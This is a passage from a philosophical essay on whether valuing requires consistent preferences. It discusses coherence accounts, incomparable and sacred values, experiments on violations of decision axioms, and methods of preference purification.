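Davidson accepts that people can be inconsistent at a single moment. A man can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, provided he never puts the two beliefs together. But Davidson thinks nobody can believe a plain contradiction while seeing that it is one. He explains such cases by supposing that the mind has partly separate compartments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the idea with his example of a man who grows a beautiful flower because he wants a neighbour to come into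 his garden. The neighbour begins to crave a look at the flower. The man's desire has caused the craving without being a reason for it, and one part of a mind can affect another in the same way. The academic with the free Saturday could keep all three of his preferences if his mind were divided like this.

If Davidson is right, large-scale inconsistency can't be part of what valuing is, because a person that inconsistent would have no values. But a perfectly coherent person may still be impossible, and repairing a cycle of preferences may still involve a loss. Davidson points out that when people change a desire because they disapprove of it, the reason comes from their other values, not from the desire they change. If the academic stops preferring television to writing because he is ashamed of his laziness, his reason comes from his ambition, not from his need for rest.

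The argument also doesn't show which preference he should drop. Davidson thought that interpretation requires some agreement about values, and that people who knew the facts and understood one another would agree on basic values. Lillehammer replies that the argument supports such agreement only for a limited range of comparatively basic values. Davidson allowed that questions of fairness and justice are remote from the values that anyone must have to count as acting for reasons. The question of how to weigh an article against an afternoon at a shelter seems at least as remote from those values.

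### An objection from the laboratory

The philosopher Patrick Suppes ran experiments on decision making with Davidson more than two decades before writing *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985). In that paper, Suppes argues that we can find out what a creature prefers without interpreting a whole mind or a language. Davidson had argued that a man who takes an apple and leaves a pear may be choosing the fruit on the left, the red one or the one he noticed first, and that working out which requires a theory of what the man says as well as what he does.

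Suppes answers that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. To find out whether someone wants the apple or the left-hand fruit, an experimenter can swap the fruits' positions, then use a green apple to see whether the colour matters. Researchers do this with animals, which cannot talk, and have learned a lot about their tastes in food and sugar solutions. Suppes adds that dogs at the door expect their owners, and that crawling babies have beliefs about what they can safely try long before they can talk about belief or truth.

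He also doubts that people can explain their most important decisions in words, and calls the belief that they can a fantasy of rationality. If he is right, an interpreter who relies on what people say about their choices may find more order in those choices than there is.

These are good objections to tying preference to language, but they are weaker against the claim that preference requires coherence. Swapping the fruit reveals what a monkey likes only if the monkey likes the same thing on both trials. If its preference changed at random with every trial, no design could distinguish a preference for apple from a preference for the left side, and after enough failures the experimenter would conclude that the monkey had no preference. So the experiment also requires coherence, but much less than Davidson claimed, because the monkey only has to be steady about the pair being tested. An experimenter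 could establish three steady preferences this way, one pair at a time, and find that they form a cycle.

### What happens when someone notices

Worsnip instead bases the demand for coherence on how people react when they become aware of their own attitudes. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under full transparency. By full transparency, he means that the person knows and consciously believes that they have all of the attitudes, without self-deception or a divided mind. People often don't reach this state, but their attitudes can still be incoherent.

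Suppose the academic considers all three options together on Saturday morning and announces all three preferences. Worsnip thinks this sounds like a joke. A man who really had these preferences would feel some pressure to change one of them. If he felt none, we should conclude that he had only partial desires and had not reached an overall preference about every pair.

The account keeps part of Davidson's idea. When we see Tim walk to the fridge for a beer, we infer that he believes there is beer in it, and the inference works only if his belief, intention and action fit together. We needn't suppose he has good reason to drink the beer, since he might be missing a child support hearing. According to Worsnip, to understand people we need to assume only that they tend towards coherence when they are aware of their attitudes, not that they do what they should.

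One worry is that some people see clearly that their preferences form a cycle and keep them. The self-torturer, who always prefers the next setting on the dial to his present one, can recite all thousand of his preferences. Worsnip replies that any theory of an attitude will sometimes contradict what people report about themselves. He adds that if we find it easy to make sense of someone who knowingly holds an apparently incoherent set of attitudes, we probably don't think the set is incoherent. This is reasonable, but it means that his account can't settle the dispute about transitivity, because his allies and opponents can all accept his definition and still disagree about which preferences are incoherent. Temkin, for example, will say that the self-torturer makes sense, and therefore that transitivity is not a genuine requirement.

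Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that people can't be aware of some combinations of attitudes while they have them. Suppose you intend to fix your car but don't believe that you intend to. As soon as you become aware of this, you do believe it, and the combination is gone. Worsnip's test therefore can't say whether the combination was coherent. Fink considers two repairs:

- The account could treat any combination as coherent if nobody can be aware of it. But Fink doubts that anyone can be aware of holding two contradictory beliefs, so this repair might excuse the clearest examples of incoherence.
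- The account could use a looser notion of awareness that doesn't involve belief. It would then condemn anyone who has an attitude without also believing that they have it, which is absurd.

Most cycles escape the objection, because a person can believe that they have three particular preferences. The first repair would matter, though, if Worsnip held the strictest view, that nobody can have cyclic preferences in full awareness, because cycles would then count as coherent.

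*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (Fullhart and Martinez 2023) raises a deeper objection. People who notice a conflict among their attitudes see that they have to give one up and reason about which, rather than losing one through mere association. If they give up an attitude because they recognise the incoherence, the incoherence explains their disposition to do so, and Worsnip can't also use the disposition to explain the incoherence. He had answered a related worry by pointing out that we can describe the dispositions without using the word "coherence", but that doesn't explain why people have them. In a later book he makes the more modest claim that the disposition is a way to recognise incoherent attitudes.

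Fullhart and Martinez propose instead that attitudes are coherent if they could all be satisfied together while the person's psychology stayed the same. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when the person carries it out. They take a preference to involve a belief that one option is better than another, all things considered. The academic's cycle then contains three beliefs about which activity is better, and these can't all be true. Each of the six ways to rank the activities without ties makes at most two of them true. Ties don't help, because a belief that one option is better than another is false if they are equally good.

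This explains why someone who notices a cycle would want to do something about it, which Worsnip's account leaves unclear. But it assumes that "better than" is transitive, which Temkin denies. It also fits some preferences badly. A woman who prefers tea to coffee needn't believe that tea is better, and she might not believe anything false even if her tastes in drinks formed a cycle.

If either account is right, a cycle is a fault by the standards of the attitudes that make it up, and a person who removes it does what those attitudes already dispose or commit them to do. That is a strong reason to call cycles separable from valuing in general. But neither account identifies which preference to remove. Fullhart and Martinez can say that the academic should drop whichever of his beliefs about what is better is false, but this helps him only if there is a fact about which activity is better and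 he can discover it. On Worsnip's account, the academic may also escape inconsistency by reducing his preferences to partial desires, but he would still have to decide what to do on Saturday.

Neither account counts against preferential gaps. Someone who knowingly says they have no preference between losing the pyramids and losing the giant panda doesn't sound as if they are joking, and they needn't believe anything false. So the strongest arguments that preferring requires coherence support transitivity but not completeness.

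### Values that refuse a price

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some values require incompleteness. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he observed that many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to spend a month away from their husband or wife, though they might well take a job that kept them away for as long. He explained this by what it means to be a friend or a spouse:

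1. Having a friend consists partly in having certain attitudes towards the friendship.
2. One of these is refusing to treat the friendship as something that money could match or outweigh.
3. A person who would name a price for a friendship lacks this attitude.
4. So that person does not have the friendship.

On this argument, if an adviser persuaded a woman to work out how many dollars each of her friends was worth, he would either destroy the friendships or show that she never had them. He would not discover how much she valued her friends, because refusing to compare them with money is part of valuing them. No procedure could remove that refusal and leave the value in place.

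The second premise is the doubtful one. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that a good friend may compare friendship with money, find friendship far more valuable, and refuse to sell just as firmly. Chang's explanation also fits better with what most people think of a man who betrays his friend for $10,000, which is that he has chosen the worse thing. They would be wrong if the friendship and the money were incomparable.

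The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates two senses of "incommensurable". In one, one value clearly outranks the other. In the other, proposed by David Wiggins, there is no true general ranking of the two. The difference matters for consistency because a person who puts any friendship above any sum of money has complete and transitive preferences about them. The usual test for a preferential gap doesn't reveal which attitude a person has. A woman who turns down both $10,000 and $10,001 for her friendship may have a gap, or she may rank friendship above all money. Asking how she would regard accepting is more informative, because taking the money would go against her preferences only if she ranks friendship first. Raz's indignant spouse sounds more like someone who ranks marriage first.

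Yet few people put friendship above money in every choice. Someone who moves to another city for a better salary takes a real risk of losing friends, and a person who thought no sum could make up for any such risk would never move. A woman who does move can still refuse to sell a friendship without contradicting herself, because losing touch with a friend is different from selling him. Broome's rule would count moving and selling as different options, since it seems reasonable to care about the difference. She can then consistently rank both keeping the friendship and taking a small risk with it for a good job above selling it.

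A complete and transitive ranking could therefore include nearly everything Raz describes, if it covers what people do and not just what they end up with. It would leave out only the refusal to think about the comparison. Raz may be right that friends don't normally think about it, but it is harder to believe that a woman who once considered the question and concluded that no offer would tempt her has stopped being a friend.

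### Chang's fourth relation

Some choices, such as between two careers, are hard even though there is nothing offensive about comparing the options. Chang argued in 2002 that in many of these cases the options are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal, because a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo.

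Most philosophers who accept that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and that they are not equally creative, conclude that the two can't be compared. Chang argues that they can. She asks us to imagine a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that starts with Talentlessi, a very bad painter who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and ends with Michelangelo. She holds that a small improvement in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, there must be a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

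The step-by-step reasoning resembles a famous bad argument about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Broome thinks hard cases arise because "better than" is vague, like "heap". Chang has replies to this, but the dispute makes little difference to a person's preferences. A woman may have a preferential gap between two careers whether she thinks they are on a par, they are incomparable, or it is vague which is better.

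The views do differ about what the person can do next. If the careers are incomparable, nothing about them supports choosing one over the other, so she can only pick arbitrarily. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. A woman who becomes a doctor in this way fills a gap in her preferences, which was not an error. She adds to what she values and keeps the values she had before.

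### Sacred values in experiments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to the comparisons Raz had in mind. They call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In a 2000 study, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on an operation that would save a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off.

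People condemned the administrator who chose the hospital's other needs over the boy. They also thought worse of an administrator who saved the boy after thinking for a long time than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two boys, they thought better of the administrator for taking his time. So people objected to an administrator seeming unsure whether a child was worth a million dollars, not to hard comparisons in general.

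This supports Raz's claim that many people regard a willingness to compare as a sign that someone lacks the right values, but it doesn't show that they are correct. An administrator might think for a long time because he cares about the other patients the money would help, and readers who called him heartless would have misjudged him. Ranking lives above money would also explain the readers' reaction, because anyone with that ranking should find the choice easy.

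Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) looked for a difference in the brain by scanning 32 American adults while they read statements such as "You are a tea drinker" and "You support gay marriage" and chose between each statement and its opposite. Afterwards, participants could earn real money, up to $100 per statement, by signing a document that contradicted their choice. They could also keep any statement out of the sale. The researchers treated a statement as sacred to anyone who refused to sell it at any price on offer.

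Two brain regions, the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, were more active when people read statements they later refused to sell than when they read statements they later sold. Earlier studies had linked these regions to judgements of right and wrong and to recalling rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by looking up a rule about what is right rather than by weighing costs against benefits. If so, people may not place these values on the common scale that other experiments found for snacks, trinkets and money.

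The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Both regions are active in many tasks, so activity there is weak evidence that someone is consulting a rule. Because of the $100 limit, the experiment also can't distinguish people who have no price from people whose price is $500. And people can sign a false statement without giving up a belief. A woman could sell her signature for $50 and vote as before, while another might refuse because she hates to lie about her religion. Still, the study used real money, and it shows that the same person can be willing to bargain over some convictions but not others.

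Following a rule does not make a person's preferences inconsistent. Someone who never signs away a religious belief but sells everything else to the highest bidder has consistent preferences.

### Choosing without a ranking

People who refuse to compare two things may still have to choose between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between staying near an old friend and taking a post abroad, and that adding $5,000 to the post doesn't give her one. Over the years she faces these choices:

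| Options | What she chooses | Does she prefer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, or go | Go | No preference |
| Stay, or go with $5,000 | Stay | No preference |
| Go, or go with $5,000 | Go with $5,000 | Yes |

An observer who inferred her preferences from her choices would conclude that she cyclically prefers going to staying, staying to going with $5,000, and going with $5,000 to going without it. She has only one of these preferences, so she has no cycle to remove. Thornley's policy would protect her from losing money if she traded back and forth.

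Incomparable values therefore lead to gaps in a person's preferences, and they lead to cycles only with some further assumption, such as that she must have an overall preference about every pair of options. Steedman and Krause's theorem suggests that she may get a cycle if she insists on having a preference about every pair, but that she can avoid one by allowing gaps. If she holds Raz's view, she has a principled reason to allow them.

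Refusing to compare can still lead to a mistake when many decisions share one budget. Suppose a health minister will not put a price on a life, and so divides $10 million equally between screening, which saves one life for every $1 million, and vaccination, which saves one for every $100,000. She saves 5 people through screening and 50 through vaccination. If the cost per life stayed the same, spending everything on vaccination would save 100. She has let 45 more people die than she had to, which is a loss by her own standards. But she can correct this by comparing how many lives each program saves for the same money, without putting a dollar value on a life.

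The size of the vaccine budget is a harder case. If she builds a road instead of buying more vaccine, an accountant can calculate how many lives she has implicitly traded for it. She may reply that this figure describes her decision, not her preferences, and in a single case that is fair. But if she would reject the same plan when someone described it as trading lives for a road, she is showing a framing effect. Tetlock has argued that people who hold sacred values often accept descriptions that obscure a trade-off, because they have to make trade-offs and would rather not notice them.

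This case comes closest to a value that depends on inconsistency. If Raz is right that admitting to a price would destroy the value, and if the minister can't avoid acting as though there were one, she can keep the value only by staying unaware of what she is doing. She would then be like Davidson's bald man, who keeps two contradictory beliefs by never putting them together. But she can instead say openly that she will spend limited sums to save strangers from small risks and that she would never sell anybody's life. Many people hold both views without embarrassment, and the two are consistent because limiting a budget and selling a person are different acts.

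## Removing inconsistencies from a person's preferences

The health minister who says openly what she will spend and what she will never sell has made her views consistent without giving anything up. Psychologists and economists have tried to help other people do the same. Some show people their inconsistencies and let them choose again, while others calculate what people would have preferred without errors. Either way, the resulting preferences may be ones the person already held or ones the procedure led them to adopt.

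### Savage's correction

Leonard Savage made independence a requirement of his own theory of choice, then broke it when he first saw two choices devised by Allais. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* gives the prizes, which depend on a draw from a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
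| Gamble C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred A to B and D to C. When he set out the tickets in this way, he saw that only the first 11 make any difference within each pair. So he asked himself whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he concluded that he should prefer C to D. He wrote that he had corrected an error, though his first answers still attracted him.

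Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that Savage's answer to the third question only added another preference to the inconsistent set. He gave it priority because he felt surer of it. He could have begun with the other pair, where C gives an 11% chance of a prize and D gives a 10% chance of a prize five times as large. If he had felt surest of his preference for D, independence would have required him to prefer B to A. Both routes make his preferences consistent but lead to opposite choices in both pairs.

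### What people do when they see a conflict

Savage already believed in the axiom, which gave him a reason to revise that most people lack. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed each of them an argument for the pattern they had not chosen, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern still broke the axiom. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* reports the same result with 147 people and real payments. Everyone read an argument against their own answers, so a wish to please the experimenter would have led people away from both patterns.

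Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of six axioms they wanted their choices to follow. For each axiom, participants could let the rule determine a real choice between lotteries or make that choice themselves. To find out how many people would accept any rule, they also offered the opposite of each axiom. For example, the opposite of transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. About 85% of people accepted the axioms and about 10% accepted the opposites. Yet people who had accepted an axiom later broke it about as often as people who had not (30% of the time versus 24%).

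People whose choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted saw the choices and the rule on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 468 conflicts with axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time and dropped the axiom 13% of the time. They left 37% of the conflicts unchanged, although seeing both together gave them something close to the full awareness that Worsnip describes. Tiredness is probably part of the reason, because in a version where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33% of their first conflicts unchanged and 65% of their last.

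The opposite rules help to separate revising from merely complying:

| Rule the person had accepted | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left as it was | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
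| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

People seem to have been revising their preferences when they changed their choices to fit transitivity, since nobody changed them to fit its opposite. They may only have been complying when they did the same for independence, because the 500 people in the online version were just as willing to change their choices to fit a rule designed to be unappealing as they were to fit independence. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who scored above average did both about equally often.

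Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on a simpler axiom. It requires someone who picks one option from three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. They concluded that people regard violations of this axiom and of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence that people regard violations of independence or the other three axioms that way. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out.

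Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design favoured the axioms. Absurd opposites may make any axiom look sensible, and only people who had accepted an axiom got the chance to revise. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposites, let everyone revise, and used lotteries that a person might have a reason to choose inconsistently. In one pair, the prizes depended on which of four events occurred:

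| Chance of the event | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is better if only the prizes and their chances matter. But taking the first carries a 20% chance of winning nothing when the second would have paid €30, and someone might choose the second to avoid regretting that.

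The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Among 237 participants, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional, and intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too. The 70% figure may be too high, because it includes anyone who declined an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing at the revision stage, and some of those people may have been tired or bored. The two experiments on transitivity need not conflict, because people may be glad to remove a cycle they see no reason for but keep one that comes from wanting to avoid regret.

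Losing money may persuade people more than argument does. In 1990 the economists Ruey-Ling Chu and Yun-Peng Chu repeatedly exploited people whose prices for gambles contradicted their choices between those gambles, and these preference reversals became rare after a few rounds. But someone can learn to name prices that nobody can exploit and still have the same opinion about which gamble is better. The result doesn't show whether people revised their preferences or only adapted to the experimenter.

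The people in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment were under no such pressure, yet their cycles disappeared over six sessions of choosing between the same pairs. Nobody had told them of a rule, so they were not complying with one. They may have discovered what they preferred all along, or gradually settled on a ranking. An experimenter could test this by starting different groups with different pairs. If the starting pair affected the final rankings, the sessions would have done more than reveal existing preferences.

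### An error or an attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can make Allais's choices without making a mistake. In expected utility theory, a 10% chance of an improvement is worth a tenth of that improvement, measured in utility. Buchak thinks reasonable people differ about how much such a chance is worth. Someone may care more about how bad the worst outcome could be than about an equally likely improvement to the best one, even if she knows the probabilities and has decided how good each prize is.

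Her theory calculates a gamble's value by starting with the utility of the worst prize and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a number that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose someone assigns $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and multiplies each improvement by the square of its chance. Gamble B offers a 99% chance of at least $500,000 and a 10% chance of the top prize, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

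| Gamble | Expected utility | Value with squared chances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

When she squares the chances, she prefers A to B and D to C, as Savage did at first. If she adopted expected utility theory and kept her utilities, she would choose B and D. She would value each prize as before but no longer give extra weight to security, which many people would say they care about.

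Her attitude can cost her money. Suppose she holds gamble A, and the organiser will announce whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it is, he will let her swap her $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. That chance would then be worth (10/11)² × 2, or 1.65, to her, so she would swap. Since she knows this now, holding A with the offer amounts to holding B, which she likes less than A. She would therefore pay a small sum to avoid the offer. A critic can treat this as a money pump and call her attitude a defect. Buchak's defenders can reply that she should decide now to keep A and stick to that decision. This reply raises the same dispute about plans as the dean's contracts did.

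Someone might also prefer A because he would deeply regret choosing B if he drew ticket 1. On Broome's way of describing options, winning nothing with that regret may be a different outcome from winning nothing without it, in which case his choices don't break independence at all. Removing the pattern would then require him to care less about regret. But a person who prefers A only because she hasn't noticed that 89 of the tickets pay the same in A and B has made an error she can correct by looking at the table. The choices are identical in all three cases, so an observer who knows only the choices can't tell what removing the pattern would change in the person.

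### Two methods of purification

Economists who advise governments or firms often can't ask people to reconsider their choices. Preference purification is meant to work out what those people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe the standard as what someone would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control.

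In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For any delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what someone should eat a week later, but this doesn't settle which snack the worker really prefers.

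The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would separate the snacks from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the hour, which can influence a choice but which the analyst treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. Suppose a worker's rankings are these:

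| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch | Apple | Nuts | Chocolate |
| Late afternoon | Nuts | Chocolate | Apple |

The method keeps only his preference for nuts over chocolate and leaves the apple unranked against either. Bernheim and Rangel also allow the analyst to discard choices made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. If the analyst counts hunger as an impairment, the man's whole after-lunch ranking remains, so the result depends almost entirely on that judgment.

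This method can never produce a cycle. If A were better than B, B than C, and C than A in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, the person could not choose anything from a list of just those three, but he has to choose one. The academic with the free Saturday watched television when he could have volunteered, so his preference for volunteering over television drops out, while his preferences for writing over volunteering and for television over writing remain. But this depends on the order in which he compared the options. He began with writing and volunteering. If he had begun with volunteering and television, he would have ended up writing, and his preference for television over writing would have dropped out instead. If each pair sometimes comes first, all three preferences drop out.

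Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker designed their method for cases where someone has to make a decision despite inconsistent preferences. For example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor uses prospect theory to estimate the patient's utility for each state of health, how much the patient's decisions distort probabilities, and how much more losses weigh than gains. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker treat the last two as biases, so the doctor removes them and uses the estimated utilities to pick the treatment with the highest expected utility.

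When only gains are at stake, the later form of prospect theory weights chances in the same way as Buchak's theory, so this method removes as a bias an attitude to risk that she defends. For the woman with squared chances, it would keep her utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and give her B instead of a certain $500,000. Savage started with the same pair of preferences but made them consistent by giving up D. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, objects that the method imposes risk neutrality and doubts that its utilities measure what its proponents intend, while granting that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately.

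It is also unclear what mistake the method corrects. The woman hasn't misjudged the 1% chance of winning nothing, since she has just read the figure. She only makes the choice that a follower of expected utility theory would make if he had misjudged it. Bleichrodt and colleagues admit that it is controversial to assume people have true underlying preferences, and defend their method as the best available when decisions have to rest on poor data. Sugden would keep such calculations but describe them as tidying the data for a public decision, so that officials' value judgements are stated openly and not presented as discoveries about what people truly prefer. That description seems more honest, and the doctor could still use the result.

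### The agent inside the shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden think that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but hunger, inattention and weak will distort the person's choices. They don't accuse economists of believing this literally, but they argue that the method makes sense only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that there is no psychological evidence for one. For example, the snack choices are usually explained by hungry people paying more attention to how filling a snack is. The same mechanism explains what people choose after lunch, when they pay less attention to hunger, and it gives no reason to treat either distribution of attention as correct.

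In one thought experiment, a man called Joe picks cake when the cafeteria displays it at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. He is then given Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but his feelings are left alone. This improved Joe knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find nothing that determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he would be inventing it, and nobody could find it by studying the ordinary Joe. Proposals to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more face a similar difficulty.

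The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance, knows that his sugar binges are bad for him, and deeply regrets them. Then it seems plain that he would prefer fruit if he made no errors, whatever goes on inside his head.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding details to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a life without any spontaneity would be too rigid. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing only enough money for fruit. If someone asked him which mood represents his true self, his answer might depend on his mood at the time.

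This reply is convincing for the Joe it describes, but there may also be people like Hausman's Joe. Some people wish they weren't eating cake while they are eating it, just as some smokers want to quit while lighting a cigarette. Regret is better evidence of a mistake when it doesn't depend on where the person is. To get that evidence, an economist would have to ask Joe about the cake in the cafeteria as well as at home.

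### Defences without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck has tried to define purified preferences without assuming that anyone already has them. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person formed them. On his account, a person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of that person whose attitudes meet every requirement of structural rationality and are otherwise as close as possible to the real ones. They are a standard to compare Joe against, and no process inside him has to produce them.

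More than one consistent version of a person may be "as close as possible" to the original. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to choose the cake. He would become consistent by giving up either intention, and each repair changes only one. Counting changes can also give the wrong answer, because dropping two trivial wishes may leave a person more like himself than dropping one conviction.

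Beck proposes breaking ties with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. He can do this because, like Hausman, he treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare and not as what welfare consists of. This may be a sensible way to decide what would benefit Joe, but it doesn't show which repair preserves what he values, because the fact that health is good for most people is not one of his attitudes.

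*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) poses a dilemma for purification. If a person's purified preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who breaks an axiom is acting against her own judgement. That is implausible for people who make Allais's choices, since they don't seem weak-willed. If the preferences are only hypothetical, they may reveal little about the person's interests as she now sees them. For example, someone who knew everything already published might not want to read, but that is no reason to keep books from someone who doesn't know it.

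Thoma's solution is to base welfare on more fundamental desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People form an overall preference from these desires when they have to choose, and they sometimes do it badly. In later work that Thoma draws on, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misdescribed the options to herself, in conflict with information she had, and would have chosen differently had she described them correctly. When her choices vary without such a mistake, Thoma concludes that her desires are too imprecise to determine which option is better for her.

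This gives a good rationale for Bernheim and Rangel's method. The method keeps the worker's preference for nuts over chocolate because both ways of weighing his desires support it, and leaves the apple unranked because they rank it differently. An economist who accepts this doesn't have to decide whether the hungry worker or the one who has just had lunch is the real one, but she often has no advice to give. Thoma also accepts that correcting mistakes about means is still a form of paternalism, although it doesn't interfere with people's ends.

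The snack experiment could involve either kind of case. A worker who chooses at four o'clock to have chocolate delivered straight after lunch may wrongly assume that he will be as hungry after lunch as he is when choosing. If he knows his own routine, he has misdescribed the options to himself, and reminding him of it would correct the choice. But if he predicts his hunger accurately and still finds chocolate more important than health at four o'clock, he isn't missing any facts.

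### Three repairs for one cycle

Even in the simplest cycle, making the fewest possible changes doesn't determine which option should come first. The academic could break his cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each repair put a different activity first. The same is true of Fred, who preferred the $4 spaghetti to the $2 pizza and the $6 saltimbocca to the spaghetti, but the pizza to the saltimbocca. Of the six ways to rank the three dishes without ties, three reverse only one of his preferences, and each of those puts a different dish first. The other three reverse two. Requiring his preferences to be consistent and as close as possible to his current ones therefore still allows any of the dishes to come first.

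The best repair may not even be among the smallest. Suppose, as before, that each improvement in the food is worth 3 points to Fred. If he decides that every $2 is worth 4 points to him, neither improvement is worth its price. His ranking becomes pizza, spaghetti, saltimbocca, which reverses two of his preferences. This ranking rests on a clear principle, that every $2 is worth the same to him. But if we had to make the fewest changes, we would reject it in favour of a ranking such as pizza, saltimbocca, spaghetti, which reverses just one preference but makes sense only if the first extra $2 matters more to him than the second.

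An adviser might instead ask how strong each preference is and reverse the weakest. Suppose Fred would give up 30 cents to act on one of his preferences and a dollar to act on each of the others. Reversing the first looks like the smallest sacrifice. This is reasonable if those amounts are stable. But Fred's preferences form a cycle because he values money differently when he thinks about $2 than when he thinks about $4, and his answers about strength may vary in the same way.

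He also can't make his preferences transitive by giving up just one and putting nothing in its place. If he still prefers saltimbocca to spaghetti and spaghetti to pizza, transitivity requires him to prefer saltimbocca to pizza. To avoid adding a new preference, he can keep at most one of the original three, though it can be any of them. His preferences then don't determine which dish to eat.

### When a repair keeps a person's values

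Even critics of purification accept some corrections. In some energy markets, several suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. A customer who switches to the cheapest supplier after someone works out the bills loses nothing she cares about, because she wanted to pay less both before and after the calculation, and the offers differed only in price.

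The students who chose a pair of gambles that was certain to leave them $10 worse off were in the same position, as is anyone who takes a worse option because of a false belief. Each of these people has an aim that stays the same under both descriptions and at every hour of the day, and that aim determines which preference to give up. An adviser can check this by varying the starting point. If the customer reaches the same tariff whichever bill she looks at first, the adviser has good reason to think he is helping her find something out. She would also have to keep her answer after hearing an argument for the other side, since some people will agree with almost any rule an experimenter shows them.

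Savage's correction might not pass this test. He reached A and C by starting from the choice he felt sure of, but someone who felt surer about D could have reasoned equally well to B and D. The values he already held may not have favoured either pair. If he had no settled view about how much security was worth, he formed one while reflecting.

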